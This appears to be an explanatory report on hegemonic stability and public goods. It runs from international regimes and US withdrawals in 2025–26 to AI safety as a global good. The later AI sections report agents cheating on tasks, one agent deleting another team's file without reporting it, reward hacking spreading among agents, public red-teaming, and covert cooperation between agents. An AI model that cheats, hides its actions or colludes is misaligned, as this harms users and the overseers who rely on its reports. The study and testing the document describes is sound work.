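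States can settle part of this argument by naming the suppliers in advance. In *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, Bailin (2001) argues that the Group of Seven (G7), a forum of rich democracies founded in the mid-1970s, did this for financial crises. Membership identified who was expected to help, and regular meetings gave each government a reason to keep its word, though governments could still be tempted to break it. At the 1978 Bonn summit, for instance, the United States agreed to raise its domestic oil prices as part of a joint plan to revive the world economy, although this was unpopular at home.

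### How institutions keep cooperation going

Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* that international regimes help self-interested governments cooperate without a dominant state. A regime is the set of rules, procedures and shared expectations that governments follow on an issue such as trade or money. It may include an organisation with its own staff, but it cannot force governments to obey.

Regimes help partly by making agreements easier to reach. Governments that have settled the general rules of trade do not need to renegotiate them for every tariff, and they already have a place to meet. They can also trade a concession on one issue for one on another. In Hausken and Plumper's model, the EC would refuse to share the cost in 1975 if bargaining and coordination costs exceeded 2.8. If an institution cut bargaining and coordination costs from 2.4 to 0.4, the EC's gain from sharing would rise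 from 0.2 to 1.2.

Regimes can also reveal cheating. Suppose the five equal members in the earlier example agree to buy the best amount, 36 units, and pay 76 each. Each then gains 68 a year. A member that secretly withholds its payment gains about 128 instead, because the others still buy 28 units. The others may notice that the supply has fallen but not know who is responsible.

If an institution identifies the cheat within a year and the others stop paying, the cheat gains an extra 60 once and then loses 68 every year. If nobody identifies it for five years, it gains an extra 300, and the others would have to withhold cooperation for more than four years to cancel the gain. Good information therefore makes retaliation a much stronger deterrent.

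The threat works only if governments care about the future. Keohane drew on the political scientist Robert Axelrod's finding that "tit for tat" does well when players meet repeatedly. A player using this strategy cooperates at first and then copies the other's last move. Regimes make governments care more about the future by connecting one dispute to many others. Under GATT, a discriminatory tariff broke rules that governed a country's trade with all the other members, so it could damage that country's reputation well beyond one product.

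Keohane accepted that American dominance had helped to create the post-war regimes. He argued that regimes are easier to maintain than to create, so they can survive after the conditions that produced them have gone. Governments that have already done the work of building an institution have reason to keep using it. Two years earlier, *The Demand for International Regimes* (Keohane, 1982) had criticised hegemonic stability theory for failing to explain why changes in regimes lag behind changes in power.

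Institutions still need money and political support. Bailin objects that the IMF and similar bodies can do little unless the richest countries back them, and that they respond too slowly to new kinds of crisis. Kindleberger had made the same complaint about speed. Keohane himself noted that governments often bend or break the rules, and that a regime can benefit its members at the expense of outsiders.

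The form of cooperation may also change as the leader declines. *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London 2008) presents a model in which a large leader is more likely to invest in institutions and gathers a small group of states that contribute a lot, while a smaller leader gathers more states but asks less of each. A treaty with many signatories can therefore reflect shallow commitments, and the number of members is a poor measure of how much of the good they supply.

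### Why would a leader tie its own hands?

Keohane explained why states keep institutions, and Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, asked why a dominant state would accept limits on its power. A state that wins a major war can dominate the others or abandon them. Weaker states fear both, and may arm themselves or refuse to cooperate. The leader makes its promise of restraint more believable by joining institutions that restrict what it can do.

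In return, the leader gets the others to accept rules that suit it while it is at its strongest. It gives up some short-term gains for an arrangement that may still favour it when it is weaker. Such an arrangement is one way for the hegemon that demands 16 from a dependent country to convince it that the demand will never rise to 30. Ikenberry thought democracies were better at making such commitments because institutions bind them more firmly.

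Ikenberry used the argument to explain why NATO and the other Western institutions survived the end of the Cold War. Many scholars had expected them to weaken once the allies no longer had a Soviet threat to unite them. He argued that the allies stayed because the institutions also reassured them about American power and, after German unification, about German power.

The rules never bound the United States tightly. Ikenberry acknowledges that it tried to commit others while leaving itself as free as possible. In 1971, it ended the dollar's link to gold without its partners' consent. Rules can create consequences for a leader that breaks its promises, but they cannot prevent it from doing so.

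### What happened as the American lead shrank?

Webb and Krasner tested hegemonic stability theory by comparing American power with the openness of the world economy. If the theory was right and the United States was no longer dominant, trade should have stagnated or governments should have closed their markets. The table combines their figures for the American share of output in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, with their growth rates for world trade and output.

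| Period | US share of OECD output near the end of the period | Annual growth of world trade | Annual growth of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949–53 | 57.7% | 5.9% | 4.9% |
| 1954–59 | 53.4% | 6.3% | 5.0% |
| 1960–69 | 40.4% | 9.0% | 6.2% |
| 1970–79 | 38.9% | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| 1980–87 | 39.8% | 2.9% | 2.1% |

The American share fell by about 17 percentage points between 1953 and 1970 and then held steady. Trade grew faster than output throughout, about 1.2 times as fast in the first period, when the United States was strongest, and about 1.4 times as fast in the last two. Finance opened up even more. Net international bank lending rose from $12 billion in 1964 to $1,485 billion in 1985, and governments removed many capital controls.

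Other evidence points less clearly to openness. Growth slowed after 1970, and exchange rates became less stable. Governments also used more quotas and other non-tariff barriers. Between 1980 and 1983, the share of manufactured imports subject to such barriers rose from 6 to 13 per cent in the United States and from 11 to 15 per cent in the EC. Webb and Krasner could not tell whether these barriers restricted trade more than the tariffs of the 1950s had.

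They concluded that the evidence contradicts the theory if the theory holds that stability requires a hegemon and that the United States had ceased to be one. Krasner had not claimed that stability required a hegemon. Defenders of the stronger version can argue that the United States was still dominant, since its economy in 1986 was nearly three times the size of Japan's. They can also argue that decline takes time to have effects, because laws, organisations and business interests outlast the power that created them.

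Either defence could be correct, but each makes the theory harder to test. If a hegemon must produce half of OECD output, the United States had lost that position by 1970, and the continued growth of trade counts against the theory. If 35 per cent is enough, the United States was a hegemon throughout, and the period does not test what happens without one. A supporter who chooses the threshold after seeing the trade figures can always make the theory fit.

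The theory's early supporters also disagreed about when American hegemony declined. Krasner thought serious decline had begun as early as 1960, while Kindleberger placed the end of hegemony between 1963 and 1971. Webb and Krasner noted that nobody had systematically analysed how long the lag between decline and closure should be. Without a date, the prediction that closure will eventually come cannot be proved wrong. If supporters explain the delay by saying that institutions keep cooperation going, they also concede much of Keohane's case.

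The theory is easier to test on particular goods. An Arab oil embargo after the 1967 Middle East war failed because the United States had enough spare production capacity to replace much of the lost oil. By 1973 it no longer had that capacity, and a similar embargo succeeded. American decline clearly mattered, although the country's total economic output was still far larger than any other's.

### Emergency dollars in 2008 and 2020

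The 2008 financial crisis was a harder test than anything in Webb and Krasner's data. European banks had taken out short-term dollar loans to buy American mortgage securities and other assets. When lenders stopped renewing those loans, the banks needed dollars that their own central banks could not create.

The Federal Reserve supplied dollars through swap lines. It gave a foreign central bank dollars in exchange for that country's currency, and the two agreed to reverse the exchange later at the same rate. The foreign central bank lent the dollars to its own country's banks, bore the loss if they failed to repay, and paid the Federal Reserve interest.

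The first swap lines, in December 2007, offered $20 billion to the European Central Bank and $4 billion to Switzerland. By the end of October 2008, the Federal Reserve had lines with 14 central banks and had removed the limits for the euro area, Britain, Switzerland and Japan. About $580 billion was outstanding in December 2008. Unlike Hoover in 1931, the Federal Reserve did not need a vote in Congress, so it could act at the speed Kindleberger thought a panic required.

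In March 2020, as the pandemic set off another rush for dollars, it made lines available to the same 14 central banks.

| Central banks | Limit in 2008 | Limit in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Euro area, Britain, Japan, Switzerland | None from October | None |
| Canada | $30 billion | None |
| Australia, Sweden | $30 billion each | $60 billion each |
| Brazil, Mexico, Singapore, South Korea | $30 billion each | $60 billion each |
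| Denmark, Norway | $15 billion each | $30 billion each |
| New Zealand | $15 billion | $30 billion |

Use of the swap lines peaked at about $450 billion in May 2020. The Federal Reserve also let other foreign central banks borrow dollars against American government bonds, but this was of little use to countries that owned few.

The loans were club goods, though any calm they brought to the markets reached everyone. The Federal Reserve chose large financial centres and economies whose troubles could spread to the United States. Iceland and Indonesia asked for swap lines in 2008 but did not get them, and China and India had none in either crisis.

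The United States had strong private reasons to provide the currency swaps. Without them, foreign banks that could not borrow dollars would have had to sell American assets in a falling market, and the swaps carried little risk. The United States therefore easily met Olson's test for a privileged group, since its own benefit justified providing the swaps even if it bore the full cost.

Other countries contributed more through the IMF. In April 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large rich and developing economies, agreed to triple the IMF's lending resources to $750 billion. Japan and the European Union had each offered about $100 billion, the same amount as the United States. This was joint supply of the kind Snidal and Keohane had described, alongside American leadership. But the k-group for emergency dollars still had one member, because only the Federal Reserve can create dollars.

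### The American withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Webb and Krasner studied a leader whose relative power had fallen. In 2025, the United States changed its policy although its power stayed much the same and its economy still produced about a quarter of world output. Size alone therefore does not explain leadership.

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the WHO and the Paris Agreement on climate change. Both withdrawals took effect in January 2026. That month he also ordered the government to leave 66 more international bodies and agreements, including the UN climate convention under which the Paris Agreement was adopted. The administration had already closed the US Agency for International Development, the country's main aid agency, and cancelled most of its programmes.

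The United States had been the largest contributor to the World Health Organization (WHO), providing about $1.28 billion over 2022 and 2023. In May 2025 China promised an extra $500 million over five years, or $100 million a year, which is less than a sixth of what the United States had been giving annually. The other members agreed to raise their compulsory dues by 20 per cent. The WHO still had to cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and announced that it would lose nearly a quarter of its staff.

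Two large health funds also fell short. Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries, sought $11.9 billion for 2026 to 2030 and had raised just over $9 billion by the end of its June 2025 summit, where the United States said it would stop contributing. The Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, sought $18 billion and had pledges of $11.34 billion in November 2025, before some of its usual donors had announced theirs. The United States was still the largest donor, but its pledge fell to $4.6 billion from $6 billion in the previous round.

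Several European governments were cutting their own aid at the time. Britain said it would reduce aid from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income by 2027 to pay for defence. So European countries did more to replace American military spending than American health spending. The joint-product model may explain this: a country's army protects that country first, while most of the benefit of a clinic in Malawi goes to people outside the donor country.

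The WHO's members found it easier to agree on rules than to replace lost funding. In May 2025 they adopted a pandemic agreement without the United States, by 124 votes to none with 11 abstentions. They did not settle how countries would share samples of dangerous germs and the vaccines made from them, a difficult part that they left to later negotiations.

**Trade rules.** The United States had weakened the World Trade Organization (WTO), GATT's successor, well before 2025 by blocking the appointment of judges to its appeals body, which stopped working in December 2019. A government that lost a case could then avoid a final ruling by appealing, because there were no judges to hear the appeal. In 2020 the European Union, China and others set up a substitute and agreed to accept its rulings in disputes with one another. Its members accounted for more than half of world trade by mid-2025, but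 it cannot bind the United States or any other country that stays out.

The wider trade rules also survived the American tariffs of 2025. Most governments continued to apply them to one another, although the United States, the largest importer, had mostly stopped. The WTO estimated that year that about 72 per cent of world goods trade still took place on most-favoured-nation terms, down from about 80 per cent. This supports Keohane's claim that regimes are easier to maintain than to create.

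Governments also looked for new markets. In January 2026 the European Union signed a trade agreement with Mercosur, a South American bloc, and finished negotiating one with India. Preferential agreements like these replace only part of an open trading system. No other importer has offered to take the goods that American tariffs keep out.

**Finance.** The United States did not leave the IMF or the World Bank, where it has great influence. In April 2025 Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said the Fed was still ready to provide dollars to other central banks. The Treasury offered help on more political terms. In October 2025 it gave Argentina a $20 billion swap line, and Trump said American generosity would depend on whether President Javier Milei's party did well in that month's elections.

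European officials had begun to discuss informally whether they could still rely on the Federal Reserve, and whether central banks outside the United States could pool their dollar reserves. A pool could be large, since foreign governments hold trillions of dollars, but much of that money is in American government bonds, which they would have to sell or borrow against during a panic. China's central bank has swap lines with dozens of countries, but these are mainly in its own currency, which does little to help a bank that owes dollars. A pool might get its members through a short crisis, but it could run out, whereas the Federal Reserve can create as many dollars as it chooses to lend.

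## Which parts of AI safety could one leader supply for everyone?

AI safety is the work of preventing accidents, misuse and other harm from artificial intelligence. Many people who study it call it a global public good, since avoiding an AI disaster would also benefit countries that paid nothing to prevent it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how companies and countries free-ride on each other's spending on safety. But AI safety consists of several goods, and while a leader could supply some of them alone, it could do little to supply others.

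*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of all three types of good. A breakthrough in proving mathematically that a system will behave as intended is a best-shot good, which needs only one successful supplier. Common standards for assessing safety depend on the combined efforts of many. Basic monitoring is a weakest-link good, because unsafe development in any one country could endanger the rest. The table classifies narrower goods in the same way.

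| Good | How efforts combine | Can the supplier shut others out? |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research, on making AI systems do what people intend | Close to best-shot | Only before publication |
| Putting that research into practice | Every developer's effort counts, and the worst may do most of the harm | Not from the wider benefit |
| Testing methods and results | Close to best-shot, though a second tester provides a check | Yes, until it publishes them |
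| Finding software flaws | Summation, with a large advantage for the best tool | Yes, from the tool and the findings |
| Repairing software flaws | Often weakest-link, since an attacker needs only one way in | Rarely, once a repair is public |
| Incident reports | Summation | Yes, if it keeps them private |
| Restraint in building or releasing dangerous systems | Weakest-link among those able to build them | No |

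### Which part is the public good?

People who apply the idea to AI disagree about what the collective good is. Blomquist and colleagues compare four statements from 2024. The statement from a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Venice focuses on safety protocols and ways to verify them. In the Manhattan Declaration, the good is scientific understanding of AI, and in a working report published by Shanghai Jiao Tong University, it is the capacity to govern AI. A UN advisory body includes all of these and adds the infrastructure countries need to develop AI themselves.

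How much a leader can do depends on which part of AI safety it tries to supply. One rich country could pay for most of the world's scientific research on AI safety, but it could not run other countries' regulators.

Sources also disagree about who should supply the good. Blomquist and colleagues think great powers might act as a privileged group, for instance by enforcing safety standards that mainly serve their own interests, but warn that acting alone could also speed up the race between them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that coalitions are often better placed than single companies or countries to deal with global AI risks. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) would give a UN scientific panel the coordinating role. According to a literature review, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026),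 researchers who write about AI races largely agree that competition undermines safety, and differ mainly on whether developers and states can make credible, enforceable promises to cooperate.

### A discovery needs one finder but many users

If one researcher found a reliable way to stop AI systems from deceiving their users and made it public, any developer could use it. A company with the best researchers and the most computing power could therefore supply much of this research alone. But scientists also check and build on each other's work, so research is not a pure best-shot good.

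A published method protects people only if developers use it, and the gap between developers is wide. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents, which carry out computer tasks on their own, cheat by taking a shortcut instead of doing the job. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

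Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 such scenarios. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

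Suppose people give agents a million tasks, 900,000 of them to GPT-6.2 Astra and 100,000 to Gemini 3.8 Flash. If both models cheated as often as they did in the tests, there would be 70,000 cases of cheating, 62,800 of them by Gemini. Halving GPT-6.2 Astra's rate would prevent 3,600 cases. Reducing Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate to that of Gemini 4 Neon would prevent 54,800. Rates in everyday use may be quite different, but with a gap this large, the leader can prevent more cheating by getting its methods into the worst models than by improving its own models.

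Even after a developer learns how to reduce cheating, models already in use may not improve. Google DeepMind made both the worst model in the table and one that cheats about an eighth as often. It may have learned how to reduce cheating only after releasing the worse, older model, but people who still use that model do not benefit. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, reports that several open-weight models were also among the worst. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer cannot correct the copies already in use.

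Bad behaviour can also spread between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with agents that could see their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. A developer whose model behaves well in isolation therefore still has reason to care about the behaviour of the models it will work with.

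### Testers do not have to be leaders

One good tester can examine every company's models and publish the results for everyone. Gray Swan does this without building any of the leading models. It lets anyone reuse its charts and data but keeps the test questions private. Excluding people from the questions makes the results more useful, because developers could otherwise train their models on the questions.

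Governments can supply testing too. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of a task force that the government set up in 2023 with £100 million. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures how often models cheat during AISI's tests. AISI used an automated monitor to read each model's reasoning and actions, and treats the results as minimum estimates because the monitor may miss some cases.

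In 2025 AISI and Gray Swan invited the public to try to make AI agents misbehave. According to Gray Swan (2025), participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models over about a month, and 62,000 succeeded. The prizes totaled $171,800. Staff and computing cost more, but many governments could afford such an exercise, so the world does not need a dominant state to pay for it.

A public tester still depends on the leading companies for access to unreleased models, and companies can refuse it unless the law requires it. AISI could test Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before its general release only because Anthropic gave it access. In those tests, the model became the first to complete both of AISI's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish.

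Governments can also keep their methods secret. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, August 2026) reported that the White House would not publish its framework for evaluating the most advanced AI. A secret framework may help American officials, but other countries cannot adopt it or check it for mistakes.

Incident reports depend on many more contributors. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has gathered 3,607 unverified reports of misbehaving agents from public posts and rates 121 of them as severe. A leading company could pay for a better database and add its own incidents, but it cannot report what happened inside other companies.

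### A warning about tomorrow's encryption

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published research that anyone could use. It described a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems, which an unreleased Anthropic model had found. Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Governments and companies are moving to newer encryption systems, many of them based on lattices, because most encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that today's computers cannot solve but a large quantum computer could.

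Anthropic had shown the results two weeks earlier to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the attack does not threaten current American standards in practice. It needs vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which were already far from feasible. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards.

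The attack matters because enlarging these systems in a certain way would increase their security much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. CIRG also expects researchers to improve the attack. Other results in the papers strengthen the case for lattices without the special structure that the attack exploits.

Publishing the papers gave everyone the discovery at once, but CIRG's advice leaves a lot of work to others. CIRG recommends that organisations keep moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they can, and design systems that let them replace a broken method quickly. It also recommends that standards bodies approve more alternatives and asks AI companies to publish their failed attempts, so that cryptographers would know which systems had resisted attack and how much effort had gone into attacking them.

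### Project Glasswing

Anthropic was more selective with Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Nolan (2026) reported in April that the company feared such a model would make large cyberattacks more likely. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give selected organisations early access, rather than releasing the model to the public, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

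The launch partners were to use the model for defensive work, and Anthropic promised to share what it learned with the industry. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Begins Project Glasswing to Hunt Software Flaws With AI* names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. All are American, and they include Google, although it competes with Anthropic, but not OpenAI. There were about 50 partners at first, and in June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more. The new partners had to meet Anthropic's entry conditions, and everyone outside the project had to use weaker models.

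Access to the model was thus a club good, but many of the repairs were closer to a collective good. Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, and everyone who installed that version benefited.

By late May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. The figures below, from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), cover serious flaws in those projects.

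| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated serious by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by security experts | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as both real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the maintainers | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

Maintainers had repaired only 14 per cent of the reported flaws, partly because many of the reports were recent and maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But maintainers were also overloaded. A serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

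Companies that could repair their own code fixed flaws faster. In three weeks, customers of a new Anthropic security product used a less powerful model to repair more than 2,100 flaws. A leader could help the slower projects by paying for more maintainers, much as donors paid for smallpox vaccination in poor countries. Anthropic has partnered with an open-source foundation to help maintainers handle the reports.

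A repair also protects only the people who install it. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September. None exploited a new kind of weakness. The victims were organisations that had neglected basic precautions, which no AI company can take for them.

### What a leader keeps back

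In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that now protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). This discovery is unrelated to the lattice results and more dangerous, and the companies published far less about it. They told the US government but are not publishing their methods.

On 2 December American agencies told the public that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" and called for a faster move to the new encryption standards (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Britain learned more through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The public warning was a collective good because anyone could act on it, while the details went to a small club whose first member was the US government.

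Secrecy can serve everyone here, because publishing the methods would help attackers before organisations had replaced the weak systems. But it also gives insiders an advantage. An intelligence agency that knew the details might be able to read other countries' messages, while outsiders cannot tell which of their systems are most at risk. The secret may not last either, because if two companies could find such weaknesses separately, a third may too.

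The same difficulty affects AI safety research more widely, because work that makes a system safer often makes it more capable, which Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". Research on making AI systems reliable, for example, also improves their performance. An agent that does not cheat is a better product, so a company has a private reason to pay for the research and to hide the results from its competitors. Mythos Preview's ability to find software flaws is equally useful for fixing software and for attacking it.

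Other safety work reveals little sensitive information, so a leader could share it without weakening its own position much. Blomquist and colleagues list shutdown mechanisms, incident response plans, and tools that detect harmful content. They suggest sharing more sensitive work through trusted intermediaries, or disclosing its main principles without the technical details. Either method would spread some of the benefit, but the leader or intermediary would still decide who gets the rest.

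### Restraint lasts only as long as the lead

A company that makes its own model safe, or decides not to build a dangerous one, is more like a factory that stops polluting a river than like Bob buying a streetlight. Everyone downstream benefits, but the factory would have caused the harm. This is one reason Blomquist and colleagues worry that calling safety a global public good could blur the responsibility of the leading developers.

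How much one company's restraint achieves depends on who else could build the same system. Suppose five companies can each build a system that has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If all five build it, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.6 per cent. If only the leader holds back, the chance falls to 7.8 per cent. But if the leader is a year ahead of the others, its restraint removes the whole risk for that year.

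In November 2026, Anthropic announced a pause that delayed training its next model. A pause like this can gain time but cannot by itself stop others from building the same system. Anthropic made a similar point about Mythos Preview, which it held back while expecting many other companies to develop equally capable models soon.

The benefit then depends on how people use the time. If competitors catch up in six months and organisations need nine months to repair and update their software, attackers will have three months to use the new models against systems that are still exposed. The leader can shorten that gap by giving defenders earlier access or paying for repairs, but organisations still have to install the updates.

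## Would a leading AI company pay for the safety of all?

By Olson's test, a company will pay for a safety measure that protects everyone only if its own gain exceeds the whole cost. The good in the earlier examples costs 20 to start and 10 per unit. If a leading AI company received a tenth of the good's value, the best amount for it to buy, if it bought any, would be 0.36 units. That would cost 23.6 and be worth 7.2 to the company, a loss of 16.4, so it would buy nothing.

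The company may still do safety work if this brings it private benefits, such as sales, good staff, lower liability or influence over future rules. The amount of work it does then depends on whether those benefits grow as it does more.

| Private benefit | Units the company supplies | Its net gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 17 for doing anything at all | 0.36 | 0.6 |
| 5 for each unit | 0 (its best purchase would lose 12.8) | 0 |
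| 8.5 for each unit | 16 | 4 |

A company may supply only a token amount of safety if its reward is good publicity for being seen to act. It could supply much more if safety increases its sales to customers who can measure how reliable a product is. If those sales bring in 8.5 per unit of safety, a company that receives a tenth of the collective value supplies more than the 9 units that a member receiving half of it would buy alone.

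### How much of the harm would reach the company?

The fraction F depends on the kind of accident. If an AI agent deletes a customer's files, the customer may leave, so the company bears much of the loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts that fierce competition will make companies spend heavily on preventing many types of accident, but argues that they neglect research into catastrophic risks that have not yet appeared.

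A company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a catastrophe would do $50 trillion of damage and wipe out a company worth $1 trillion. If the company could spend $30 billion to make the catastrophe one percentage point less likely, the reduction in risk would be worth $500 billion to the world but only $10 billion to the company's owners. The managers would suffer from the catastrophe too, so they may be more careful than the company's financial interest would justify, but shareholders could object.

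Liability can raise F. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models a company that must decide when to release a product that may be unsafe. If the company has no competitors, it releases at the right time for society when it bears the same share of the possible harm as it receives of the benefit. For example, a company that keeps a quarter of the benefit as profit, with the rest going to its users, should be liable for a quarter of the harm. If it is liable for only a tenth, it will tend to release too early.

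### The private rewards of being careful

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the private rewards for safety are strong. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is workable and others copy it to compete for staff and customers. When people join Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

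If Amodei is right, the leader gains recruits and its competitors pay for their own safety improvements. But only practices that job candidates notice would attract recruits, and he gives no figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much the practice matters.

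Amodei concedes that although a company can do more to raise other companies' standards when it is ahead, being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is therefore drawing its competitors into two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He thinks the first does not justify the second, because he considers even the best current practices badly inadequate.

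Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, went further in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026). If safety-minded people took that advice, a careful company would lose one of its main private rewards, as well as the people who do the work. Amodei's essay argues the opposite, that Anthropic's research and example make AI less dangerous than it would be without the company. Nobody can observe a world without Anthropic, so the dispute depends on whether the company has spread caution faster than haste.

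### Racing when nobody wants to race

Competition gives companies a reason to hurry even when their liability is set correctly. In Choi and colleagues' model, two companies can each release a product now or test it privately first. The first to release wins a larger share of the market, so both may release early even though their combined profits would be higher if they waited.

But the companies can also release too few products early, even from their own point of view. They use similar technology, so if one releases its product, the other learns whether its own is likely to be safe. When private testing is unreliable, each may wait for the other to take the risk, like the two fishermen who each hoped the other would pay for the lobbying.

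In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. More companies mean more spending on speed and a more dangerous race. In a crowded market, companies keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

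In an invented example, five companies are racing, and there is a 40 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which each would lose 100. If there is no catastrophe, one of them wins a prize worth 100, and each is equally likely to win. Each company can therefore expect to gain 12 from the prize and lose 40 from the catastrophe, a net loss of 28. If one company drops out and the risk falls to 38 per cent, that company can expect to lose 38, because it can no longer win the prize. It therefore stays in the race, although all five would prefer that nobody raced.

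Executives who warn about AI while building it may therefore be sincere. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, companies in this position may want regulation because common limits would relieve the pressure on all of them. In the model, one company can also make the race safer by committing to go slower, but only if its competitors believe the commitment and so have less need to rush.

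Fewer competitors would also make the race safer in this model. But OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* points out that competition helps prevent concentration of power. A company with no competitors might have time to be careful, but nobody could easily stop it if it was careless.

### Does a longer lead make a company more careful?

A company that is well ahead can spend time on safety without being overtaken. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how much in a model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

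Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a competitor's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. A team does not care who wins when e is 0, and considers a competitor's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

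Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the second team can overtake only by setting its own below s − Δ. Overtaking is worth just under s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team holds back as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader can raise its safety to that level without being overtaken. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster.

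| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Enmity 0.3 | Enmity 0.6 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67% | 83% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 50% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

A longer lead makes the leader safer until the lead equals the enmity. After that it makes no difference, because the leader is already taking every precaution. Lower enmity can have the same effect. With a lead of 0.3, halving enmity from 0.6 to 0.3 removes the remaining risk.

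Extra teams raise the risk because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. If enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. Nobody knows how to measure capability, safety or enmity on such scales, so these figures are not forecasts. The model also leaves out any harm that a losing team's AI might do.

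Enmity can also stop a leader from helping its competitors. If a competitor is going to win anyway, making its AI 10 percentage points safer is worth 0.07 to the leader when enmity is 0.3 and nothing when it is 1. Commercial rivalry further discourages the leader from helping, since safer products sell better. Enmity may be higher in AI than in most industries. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* advises treating AI companies as rational actors who believe that whoever wins the race will decide humanity's fate.

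*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that races are usually more dangerous when a small advantage greatly improves the chance of winning. AI development may be such a race, because a company can use its best model to help build the next one.

### When the company behind takes the risk

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader always wins, so only its precautions matter. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), the laggard can win by taking fewer precautions. Under that assumption, a longer lead can make the race more dangerous.

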